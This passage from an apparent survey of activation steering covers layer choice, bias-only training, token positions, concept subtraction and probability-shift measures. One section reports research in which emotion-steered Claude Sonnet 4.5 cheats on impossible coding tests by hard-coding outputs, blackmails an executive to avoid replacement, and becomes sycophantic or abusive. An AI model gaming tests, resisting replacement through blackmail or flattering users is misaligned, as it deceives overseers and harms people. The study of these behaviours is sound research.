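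In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for editing a band of layers. They trained vectors at every other layer from 6 to 28 to make Qwen3.5-9B tutor in seven different ways, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain a step. For all seven, editing all 12 layers produced the intended kind of response significantly more often than editing layer 20 alone, even though they lengthened the layer-20 edit to match the combined length of the 12 edits.

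Matching the lengths doesn't quite make the two edits equal. Norms grow with depth, so an edit of the same length is stronger relative to the activation at layer 6 than at layer 20. Putting the whole length at one layer may also push that edit past its usable range. Layer 20 may not have been the best choice, either. When Fawzi and colleagues removed the edits at layers 6 to 12, six of the seven kinds of response got worse. Removing those at layers 14 to 20 hurt three, and removing those at layers 22 to 28 hurt none. The results support editing early and middle layers together, but they don't show how well the best single layer would do.

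Editing every layer gives mixed results even with one method. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) started from LoRA adapters, which are small trained changes to a model's weights, and computed the vector that best approximates an adapter's effect on the hidden states. They then measured how often three models used analogies, bullet points or sophisticated language when steered to do so.

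| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.5% | 35.4% |

Most of the fall in Mistral came from analogies, which dropped from 16.6 to 0.3 per cent. Qwen, which gained most, also had the most concentrated edit. Its vectors' squared length was spread over the equivalent of about 7 layers, compared with 11 in Mistral and 20 in Gemma. That may mean a few layers produced most of the edit's effect, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

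In *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), adding mean-difference vectors at all layers scored close to 0.8, as did following the gradient of a classifier. Edits at a single layer scored between 0.52 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Editing every layer therefore avoided the risk of picking a bad layer, but scored slightly lower than editing only the best one.

The number of edited layers can be the main control on steering strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) scales attention keys instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. At each new token, the method first edits all layers. If the edited model's most likely token is too improbable under the unedited model, the method drops the least important half of the layers from the edit and tries again. The same check would work for activation addition, although it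 needs extra forward passes at some tokens.

Editing one layer in the middle of the network is the best starting point, because the strength of a single edit is easy to interpret and validation data can identify which layer to use. If that edit damages the text before it has enough effect, a band of layers is worth trying, with a lower strength at each layer to keep the total similar.

### Constant edits as biases, and vectors learned by training

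A feed-forward part ends by multiplying an intermediate vector a by a matrix W and, in some architectures, adding a bias b that is the same for every token. If the program then adds a constant vector e to the stream, the new hidden state is

h + (W a + b) + e = h + W a + (b + e)

Replacing the bias b with b + e gives exactly the same hidden state at every token of every prompt. If the model has no bias at that point, the program can create one with the value e. The 1/√d proposal suggests this so that the edited model can be saved and shared as an ordinary checkpoint.

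Adding a vector to the residual stream is equivalent to adding a bias only if the vector is the same at every token. A bias cannot reproduce an edit that is scaled to each token's own norm, depends on how much of the concept is already present, or applies only to the last prompt token. In architectures that normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, the bias must be added after that normalisation.

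Training can also find such a bias. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, put one trainable vector after every layer, froze everything else, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 8 billion. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on problems of the same kind:

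| Model | Unedited | One vector per layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors matched or beat full fine-tuning in six and trailed it by at most 7 points in the rest. Sinii and colleagues conclude that training with rewards mainly amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the answer format. The reward required a particular format, and a base model that scores 0.6 per cent may often be failing to use it.

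*Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 bias parameters without using any correct answers as labels. It samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that agree with the majority.

A vector at one layer can recover much of this gain, but usually not all of it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each on six mathematics benchmarks. Vectors at most layers improved on the unedited model. No single vector matched a full set of vectors at all layers when tokens were sampled from the model's distribution, but several did when the most probable token was always chosen. This is probably because one vector makes the right tokens more probable but doesn't concentrate the distribution on them as much as many vectors can.

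They also tested the assumption that later blocks merely pass an edit along, by following each edit through the rest of the network. In Qwen, the change one layer later was nearly the same for every token, with cosines of at least 0.8 to the average change. The cosine fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3. However, the change was almost orthogonal to the vectors that training had found for those layers. Edits from these trained vectors would therefore add up more like the 0.15 case than the 0.65 case, unlike edits from the mean-difference vectors that Nelwan and Wicaksono measured.

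The last-layer vector in Qwen mostly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's improvement.

### Which tokens to edit

A transformer computes the hidden states of the prompt once and stores the keys and values that later tokens use to attend to it. An edit to a prompt token therefore keeps influencing the answer after the program has stopped adding the vector. An edit to generated tokens acts directly on each new prediction and also affects later predictions, because those tokens become part of the context.

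The usable strength depends heavily on which tokens receive the edit. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four choices, and the largest coefficients in its experiments were:

| Edited tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

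These are search limits rather than measured breaking points, but they differ by a factor of up to 27 within one model. Reporting a coefficient without the edited positions therefore makes it as hard to reuse as omitting the layer would. The low limits for whole prompts are plausible because editing every prompt position changes everything the model processes before it generates any text.

In the 1/√d experiments, editing every token moved the safety scores further in both directions than editing only the last token, but editing only the last token allowed a wider range of stable strengths. While generating examples to learn from, Fawzi and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 at the last prompt token and 1.0 at generated tokens, to shape the answer without much disturbing the model's processing of the prompt.

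An edit can also stop after the first few tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, call this Prefix Steering. They edit one or five tokens, starting at the last prompt token, and then let the model continue unedited. They tested it on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were safety, sentiment, politeness, writing the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and writing it in plain text.

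The theoretical motivation for editing an existing token is that it can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. A head takes a weighted average of earlier tokens' values, with each token's weight depending on its key. Zhu and Zhu prove that an edit can change one token's key and value so that the head's output is what an extra prompt token would produce. The proof requires a direction that changes the relevant attention score without changing the value. It also covers only a single head with all other hidden states held fixed, so it doesn't show that whole prompts and edits are interchangeable.

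A second result gives an exchange rate between strength and duration. Suppose an edit has strength λ at every token in a set S. To get a similar output from one attention head by editing only token j, the strength should be

β = λ × (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

If 128 tokens receive equal attention and λ = 0.1, then β = 12.8. If token j receives four times the average attention, β = 3.2. The match between editing token j alone and editing all 128 tokens is exact when the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, β calculated this way came closer to the effect of editing 128 tokens than the other strengths tested. It isn't necessarily the best strength to use, because it matches the full edit's effect on attention, including any harm.

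In the main experiments, editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that came from editing every token, and preserved more accuracy on mathematics problems or MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Editing one token generally preserved more accuracy than editing five but gave weaker control. In some cases, editing every token gave the strongest control. Schedules that gradually reduced the edit's strength, or adapted it to each token, gave more control than the short edits in several tasks, but didn't consistently do better on both control and accuracy.

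The formatting results are the most surprising, because the short edits influenced how the model wrote its final answer even after a long stretch of unedited reasoning. Activation edits did better than an ordinary written instruction on plain-text answers and safety, while the instruction did well on boxed answers, sentiment and politeness. Models may already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to box them would match that tendency, unlike an instruction to write plain text.

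The advantage over editing every token may be partly due to the coarse search over edit strengths. For additive edits, Zhu and Zhu tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The best strength for a continuous edit could easily lie between 0.1 and 1, in which case the edit would look either too weak or too harmful at the strengths they tried. Testing a finer grid for both methods would settle this.

A short edit is a good first choice for a behaviour that depends largely on the opening words, such as refusing a request. A concept that should appear throughout a long text probably needs an edit that continues or restarts at intervals. Another option is to set the strength separately at each position, as *Steer Like the LLM* does.

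It isn't clear why a short edit's effect lasts after the edit ends. The edited token's stored keys and values could still be influencing the model, or the words generated during the edit could be enough on their own. The "To" experiment shows that a single word can be enough in at least one case. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the unedited model the opening of a steered answer and letting it continue. If the behaviour persists to the same degree, the text alone accounts for the effect.

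## Subtracting a concept

Removing a concept from a hidden state h can mean three different edits. All three change only the state's component along the concept direction v̂, whose signed length is z = h·v̂. They differ in how they change z.

Fixed subtraction takes away the same length s at every token:

h′ = h − s v̂

Projection removal deletes whatever component the state has:

h′ = h − (h·v̂) v̂

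The third edit moves the component to a reference value z₀, such as its average on neutral text. It is the projection-matching rule of Stolfo and colleagues with a different target:

h′ = h − (h·v̂ − z₀) v̂

Suppose one state has a component of 3 and another has −1, and the fixed subtraction is 5.

| Edit | State that starts at 3 | State that starts at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction, s = 5 | −2 | −6 |
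| Projection removal | 0 | 0 |
| Shift to a reference value | z₀ | z₀ |

Fixed subtraction keeps the two states 4 apart, so later blocks can still use the difference in how much of the concept each one had. The other two edits erase that difference. But fixed subtraction removes the same amount even from a state that has nothing to remove. The second state had none of the concept and ends at −6, perhaps far below any value that ordinary text produces. A smaller s doesn't solve this. With s = 3, the first state reaches 0, but the second still falls to −4.

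### Finding the neutral level

Projection removal deletes the hidden state's component along the concept direction, so it needs no strength setting. If the hidden state has cosine k with that direction, the edit has relative strength c = −k. At a token with a cosine of 0.05, the edit is only 5 per cent of the activation norm, which can be much smaller than a fixed subtraction.

Deleting a concept's component assumes that a component of zero means the concept is absent. In the toy model of joy and cooking, the neutral texts had an average joy component of 1, so deleting the component would change them too. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that last-layer hidden states cluster far from zero, so deleting a component can alter neutral text as well as the text it targets.

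Shifting to a reference value z₀ avoids this if z₀ comes from suitable examples. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which deals with vision networks, suggests using either the average over samples without the concept or a low quantile of all the values. However, the shift raises values below z₀ as well as lowering those above it. With z₀ = 1, the state that starts at −1 gains 2 units of the concept the experimenter wanted to remove.

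A one-sided edit fixes that:

h′ = h − max(0, h·v̂ − z₀) v̂

This lowers the state at 3 to z₀ and leaves the state at −1 unchanged. *The Assistant Axis* uses a floor instead of a ceiling to keep a model in its usual assistant character. The floor is the 25th percentile of the component over 912,000 responses, some in the default character and some in other roles, which is also roughly the average for the default assistant. The edit had useful effects only when it was applied to several layers at once.

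Even with the right neutral level, deleting the whole component may change the state more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) points out that orthogonal projection is generally not the smallest edit that erases a concept. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) consider all edits that multiply the state by a matrix, add a constant, and give the result zero covariance with the concept's presence. They find that orthogonal projection is the smallest such edit on average if the hidden states have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction.

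Real hidden states don't satisfy those conditions. For a single concept with a difference-of-means direction, the general solution reduces to

h′ = h − [v̂ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (v̂ᵀΣ⁻¹v̂)] v̂

where μ is the mean of the hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. The edit still moves the state along v̂, but it measures from the mean and allows for correlations.

For example, suppose that formal texts have a higher joy component, although joyful texts are no more formal than others. The joy component has variance 2, formality has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. If a text is 3 above average on joy and 2 above average on formality, moving its joy component to the average removes 3. The formula removes only 1, because formality accounts for the other 2. Over all texts, the mean squared change is 1 with the formula and 2 with moving the joy component to the average.

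This method requires estimating Σ, which has about 8 million distinct entries for a 4,096-dimensional stream. Zero covariance rules out only linear traces of the concept, and the later blocks are nonlinear, so they may still pick up other traces. For a first experiment, the one-sided edit is simpler and needs only the neutral average.

### What lies on the negative side

Whether a negative component means anything depends on the contrast behind the vector. For the vector that Turner and colleagues built from "Love" and "Hate",

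−(Love − Hate) = Hate − Love

Subtracting it is the same edit as adding a hate vector. An experimenter who only wanted less affection would get hostility.

The joy-minus-neutral vector has no named opposite. In the toy model, the joyful texts averaged 4 and the neutral ones 1, a gap of 3. Subtracting this gap once takes the average joyful text to the neutral level, as intended, but it takes the average neutral text to −2, lower than any text in the example. The model may never have learned a meaning for hidden states there, and nothing about how the vector was built implies that they should mean sadness.

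The effect of subtracting a vector is harder to predict when the vector was built against the average of many concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues listed the tokens that each emotion vector lowers most through the unembedding. Subtracting the vector raises those tokens by the same direct route. Some lists suggest an opposite emotion. The vector for "sad" lowers "excited" and "excitement", and the one for "calm" lowers "desperate". The opposition isn't always mutual, since the vector for "desperate" lowers "pleased" and "enjoying" rather than words for calm. Other lists have no clear theme, such as the one for "surprised", which includes "dignity", "tonight" and "glad".

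Gaintseva and colleagues also analyse an edit that depends on a meaningful opposite, the reflection

h′ = h − 2(h·v̂) v̂

Subtracting twice the component along the concept vector reverses its sign, so 3 becomes −3 and −1 becomes 1. This makes sense for swapping two opposed concepts, but using it to remove a concept would add that concept wherever the component was negative.

If a concept has an opposite, the experimenter can build a vector for that opposite. *PERSONA* (2026) uses two vectors for each of the five main dimensions of personality, one for each end, such as outgoing and solitary. The sign of the coefficient selects the vector and its absolute value sets the strength, so the method does not have to assume that the negative of the "outgoing" vector means "solitary".

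### Steering Claude towards and away from emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues tested how adding and subtracting concept vectors affects the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used fixed edits between −0.1 and +0.1 times the average activation norm, at most a fifth of the strength they used in their experiment on the model's preferences.

In one evaluation, the model had to complete seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. One task asked for a function that adds up a list faster than Python can. The test lists happened to be regular sequences, so the model could pass with a formula that fails on other lists.

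In another test, the model played an email assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone.

| Edit | Cheating, seven tasks (strength 0.1) | Cheating, list task (strength 0.05; 30% unedited) | Blackmail (strength 0.05; 22% unedited) |
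|---|---|---|---|
| Add "desperate" | about 70% | 100% | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | about 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | about 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | about 65% | 100% | 66% |

Adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects in every column. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because a rate of 22 or 30 per cent cannot fall far. On the list task, the edits raised the rate by 70 points and lowered it by 30, the largest fall possible.

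Subtracting "calm" is not the same as adding "desperate", even though both made the model cheat every time on the list task. In an example with "desperate" added, the model's reasoning showed no visible emotion. In one with "calm" subtracted, the model wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

At a strength of −0.1, subtracting "calm" often led the model to email the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing the executive. That doesn't count as blackmail, so a strong subtraction could look safer on this measure even though the behaviour was at least as bad.

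Some results differ from what the emotions' names suggest. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate of blackmail. The edited model's responses were confident and contained few moral reservations, whereas the unedited model's responses usually included some concern even when it did blackmail. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the rate, so the effect doesn't depend on the emotion's pleasantness alone.

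The third test scored replies to very implausible claims for sycophancy and needless harshness. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" raised sycophancy, while subtracting them lowered it but raised harshness. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unedited model disagreed politely. With "loving" at +0.1, it praised the user's gift, and at −0.1 it rejected the claim more bluntly than the unedited model had. With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

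Subtracting a pleasant emotion again differed from adding an unpleasant one. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made replies harsher, but its effect on sycophancy varied with the strength of the edit. None of these edits removed flattery without changing the rest of the reply.

In Zhou's study of earthquake damage, adding the fear vector nearly tripled the share of unsafe buildings that the model identified, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. Adding a happiness vector had no significant effect, so happiness did not act as the opposite of fear. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), changing the sign of behaviour vectors also roughly reversed their side effects on safety.

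The result on buildings may be clean partly because the edit mainly moved a threshold along a single scale, which it can do in either direction. Zhou found that adding fear made the model more likely to call any building unsafe, but no better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. Open-ended text has no such scale, which may be why the emotions changed the writing in different ways even where the rates mirrored each other.

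### When subtraction brings in something else

Subtracting one way of speaking can bring out another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active when the model gave disclaimers about being an AI. At a coefficient of −200, about a quarter of the average activation norm over the prompts in magnitude, the model spoke as "we" instead of giving the disclaimers. The text remained coherent.

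In Qwen3-1.7B, both adding and subtracting the corresponding feature lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer, which was 87.5 per cent without an edit and zero at +1,000. At +500 the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the sign that reveals an effect varies by model, so both have to be tested.

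Subtracting several concepts together can do damage that none of them does alone. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, at −500 did not spoil a recipe for tomato soup or instructions for changing a tyre. Subtracting all three kept the sentence structure of both texts but filled it with placeholders. The combined edit vector was 1.9 times as long as each single one. Its length probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a single-feature edit of about the same length produced a different kind of output.

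A vector for a personality trait can also contain whatever all personalities share. *Personality Vector* (2025) tested this with differences between model weights rather than hidden states. Subtracting the vector for a high level of a trait lowered the model's score on a personality questionnaire, and subtracting the vector for a low level raised it. But the edited models also began to say that, as AIs, they had no feelings. The paper attributes this to a large component that the vectors share, which includes ordinary conversational habits. The same could happen with activation vectors, unless the baseline is an average over many traits.

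*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives a broader reason not to assume that every trait can be freely turned up or down. In its audit of two open-weight models, some traits were present by default, some responded to steering, and some resisted the standard method of extracting a vector. Pairs of traits interfered destructively only when both responded to steering. A trait's starting level therefore affects what an edit can do, and experimenters should measure it before subtracting a vector.

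### Inputs and vectors that respond in reverse

Even if subtraction works on average, it can have the opposite effect on some inputs. Tan and colleagues reported this in 2024 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They measured the logit of the answer that shows a behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, using multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to this difference against the multiplier and called its slope steerability. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, so subtracting the vector makes the behaviour more likely. In many of the datasets with such inputs, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

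Braun and colleagues found something similar in Llama-2-7B-Chat a year later. Adding a vector moved about a third of samples the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across 36 datasets. Seven ways of writing the extraction prompts gave similar results, although some of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with each other. Most of these experiments used a multiplier of +1, so they don't establish how often subtraction moves samples the wrong way.

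A single slope fitted across positive and negative multipliers can hide a difference between adding and subtracting a vector. Suppose adding a vector raises the logit difference by 2 per unit and subtracting it does nothing. Over Tan and colleagues' seven multipliers, the fitted slope is exactly 1. A vector that changes the logit difference by 1 per unit in both directions has the same slope, but only this second vector can suppress the behaviour. Fitting a separate slope for each sign would distinguish the two vectors.

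Steerability can be partly predicted before any steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* compares it with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two group means divided by the groups' total variance. Across six newer models and 38 datasets, the correlation was 0.76. In artificial data with a known concept direction, a higher ratio also came with a more accurate vector. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to collect better examples, but a high ratio is less reassuring about subtraction because steerability is again measured as a single slope.

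Adding a concept vector sometimes suppresses the concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) studied difference-of-means vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each of the five concepts studied, all three models had vectors that separated texts with the concept from texts without it but suppressed the concept when added. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen ranked a text with the concept above one without it 97 per cent of the time, but adding more of the vector steadily reduced wealth-seeking answers.

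Unlike in Tan and colleagues' cases, the reversal here holds on average over inputs, and the vectors are good detectors. Torop and colleagues searched many heads for the strongest examples, so their results show that such vectors exist, but not how common they are. Residual-stream vectors may behave differently because they combine the output of many heads.

Torop and colleagues detect the reversal from later heads, without generating text. They add the vector at several strengths and read the later heads at the last token of a question. For each head that detects the concept well, they measure the component of its output along its own concept vector. If these components fall on average as the strength rises, the later heads are responding as if the concept were absent, and the sign should be flipped. This rule classified 81 per cent of 90 selected vectors correctly.

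Torop and colleagues then applied it to Inference-Time Intervention, an older method that edits the attention heads that best detect a concept. Flipping the signs it indicated improved 27 of 30 results. For truthfulness in Gemma, the unedited score was 0.71. Subtracting the original vectors should have lowered the score but raised it to 0.75, while subtracting the vectors with corrected signs lowered it to 0.65. The three results that did not improve were all in Qwen, and they do not explain why.

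Testing a single residual-stream vector directly takes less work. The experimenter can add and subtract a small multiple of the vector on prompts that weren't used to build it, then count how many shift as intended in each case.

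## Measuring the shift in next-token probabilities

One forward pass with the edit and one without it give two probability distributions for the next token. Comparing them is the quickest way to test an edit, because it requires no sampling or judging of text. However, several measures are available for this comparison, and which of two edits appears stronger can depend on the measure.

In the table, p and y are a token's probability and logit in the unedited model, p′ and y′ are the same quantities after the edit, and ln is the natural logarithm.

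| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | p′(z) − p(z) | How much more often will token z come next? |
| Change in log-probability | ln p′(z) − ln p(z) | By what factor did z's probability change? |
| Change in log-odds | ln[p′(z)/(1 − p′(z))] − ln[p(z)/(1 − p(z))] | How far did z move against all other tokens together? |
| Change in logit difference | (y′_a − y′_b) − (y_a − y_b) | Did the edit favour token a over token b? |
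| Two-option probability | p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)) | How likely is a if the model has to answer a or b? |
| Concept probability | Σ p(z) over a set of concept words | How likely is the next token to be a concept word? |
| KL divergence | Σ p′(z) ln[p′(z)/p(z)] over the vocabulary | How much did the whole distribution change? |

For the two-option probability and the concept probability, the experimenter calculates the value with and without the edit and compares the two.

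### Equal changes in logit, unequal changes in probability

Suppose an edit raises one token's logit by 2 and leaves every other logit alone. This multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e², or about 7.4. The change in its probability depends on where it started:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds | KL divergence |
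|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06 points | 2.00 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 2% | 13% | 11 points | 1.88 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 points | 0.57 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 99.7% | 1.7 points | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 |

The change in probability makes the edit look more than three times as strong on a prompt where the token starts at 50 per cent as on one where it starts at 2 per cent, and makes it look almost ineffective when the token starts near 0 or 100 per cent. Log-probability corrects this for rare tokens but not for likely ones, and only log-odds gives the same result in every row.

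*Forbidden Facts* (2023), which studies how Llama 2 models obey an instruction not to say a certain word, proves that adding c to a token's logit y_z always raises its log-odds by exactly c. The token's odds are exp(y_z) divided by the sum of exp(y_k) over all the other tokens, so the addition multiplies the numerator by e^c and leaves the denominator unchanged. In the paper's example, raising a token's probability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent takes a logit increase of 9.22, yet the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01.

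The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2-XL to find where the model recalls facts. When it corrupted the prompt with random noise, the effect at the last token of a sentence's subject was 1.74 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

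Log-odds are therefore the better measure for comparing or averaging results across prompts with different starting probabilities. They don't isolate the change in the token's own logit, though, because they also fall when the edit raises a competitor's logit. They can also make a trivial change look important. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million adds 2.3 to its log-odds, but no reader of the output would notice. Also reporting the probabilities before and after the edit avoids this problem.

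### Comparing chosen answers

The logit difference suits questions with two opposed answers, a and b. It equals ln(p(a)/p(b)), and anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with some activations copied from "The Louvre is in", then comparing the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". Subtracting one logit from the other removes any general push towards naming a city and leaves the model's preference between the two.

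The two-option probability contains the same information on a different scale:

p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y_a − y_b)))

The two-option probability of "A", p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)), is 50 per cent at a logit difference of 0 and 88 per cent at a difference of 2, and it also flattens out near 0 and 100 per cent. It is easy to read on multiple-choice tests such as those of Panickssery and colleagues, but it doesn't show the total probability of the two answers. Suppose an edit cuts the probability of "A" from 60 to 0.09 per cent and that of "B" from 30 to 0.01 per cent. The two-option probability of "A" rises from 67 to 90 per cent, although the model now almost always writes something else. The sum p(a) + p(b) shows this, falling from 90 to 0.1 per cent. A general bias towards "yes" can also shift a yes-or-no comparison without any change in the concept.

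With more than two options, their mean logit can serve as the reference. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. If the other three logits fall by 2, the mean falls by 1.5, so the correct answer gains 1.5 relative to the mean even though its own logit hasn't changed.

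### Concept words and the whole distribution

Many words relate to a concept such as weddings, and an edit may raise the probabilities of some more than others. The sum of their probabilities is the chance that the next token is any of them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead use the mean change over the set. If the total probability of 50 words rises from 1 to 11 per cent, the sum changes by 10 percentage points and the mean by 0.2, so anyone reporting a shift has to state which measure they used.

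KL divergence requires no word list, because it covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the edit changes nothing, and each token's term shows how much that token contributes. For example, on the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", a wedding vector changes GPT-2-XL's prediction almost entirely through "wedding", which contributes 0.781 to the divergence. The next-largest contribution, from "br" (the start of "bridal"), is 0.024.

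An edit can produce a large KL divergence just by ruining the text, so a large value doesn't show that the edit worked. On dozens of prompts, Turner and colleagues compared adding an anger vector to GPT-2-XL with adding a random vector of the same length, and the random vector usually caused the larger divergence. KL divergence is therefore most useful for measuring how much an edit disrupts the model's predictions, alongside a separate measure of how far the edit moved the concept.

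The order of the two distributions also matters. The formula in the table averages over tokens sampled from the edited model. Swapping p and p′ averages over tokens sampled from the unedited model, and gives the average drop in their log-probability after the edit. This version is more sensitive to tokens that the edit suppresses, so it is a good check on subtraction.

### Comparing an edit with a real change of input

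Unlike these measures, the normalised effect shows whether a shift is large for that model, by dividing it by the shift that a real change of input produces. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used it to test directions for truth in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Each direction came from true and false statements on one subject, such as which country a city is in. It was scaled so that adding it once would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by a probe along that direction. The test statements were on a different subject, the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt gave two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE and asked the model to label a third statement. The edit changed the hidden states at the end of that third statement.

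Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For an edit that adds the truth direction to false statements,

normalised effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

The normalised effect is 0 if the edit changed nothing and 1 if the model labelled edited false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.5 for edited false ones, the normalised effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. In the reverse test, which subtracts the direction from true statements, the roles of true and false swap.

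| Texts behind the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

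The difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression in the smaller model, even though the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. This is more evidence that a direction can detect a concept well without working well when added. Subtracting the truth directions came closer to the effect of actually changing the input than adding them did, especially in the larger model.

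The direction in the last row came from text with no true or false content, only likely and unlikely endings, yet its normalised effect reached 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish translations are also the more probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. A value near 1 therefore shows that the edit reproduces the effect of a real change on the answer, but it does not show that the direction represents the intended concept.

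Later work gives one reason to expect a truth direction to exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict later tokens.

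The method carries over to other concepts if a natural comparison exists. For a joy vector, an experimenter could add a joyful sentence to the prompt, measure how much it raises the log-odds of joyful words, and divide the edit's effect by that rise. Log-odds are better here than the probabilities Marks and Tegmark used, because probabilities barely move when the model is already confident. The ratio is unreliable if changing the prompt hardly affects the answer, since dividing by a tiny number makes any edit look powerful.

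*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a related fraction, the share of the original logit difference that an intervention removes. An intervention that cuts the difference from 4 to 0.5 removes 88 per cent of it. The same intervention would score zero on a count of flipped answers, because the original answer still has the higher logit.

### The wedding vector in GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues tested how a wedding vector changed predictions on ordinary web text. They subtracted GPT-2-XL's hidden states for a space from those for "weddings" and added the difference at layer 16 of 48, with a raw coefficient of 1. They then ran the model with and without the vector on 500 documents, about 500,000 tokens. The documents came from a larger sample in which half contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon".

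For every token that occurred more than 20 times, they averaged the change in log-probability over the places where it actually came next. They ignored predictions at the edited positions. The typical probabilities in the table are the exponentials of the average log-probabilities.

| Token | Mean change in log-probability | Factor | Typical probability before | Typical probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
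| bride | +1.62 | 5.1 | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| wedding | +1.03 | 2.8 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| OG | +0.87 | 2.4 | 0.0013% | 0.0030% |
| married | +0.86 | 2.4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Image | −0.37 | 0.69 | 15.9% | 11.0% |

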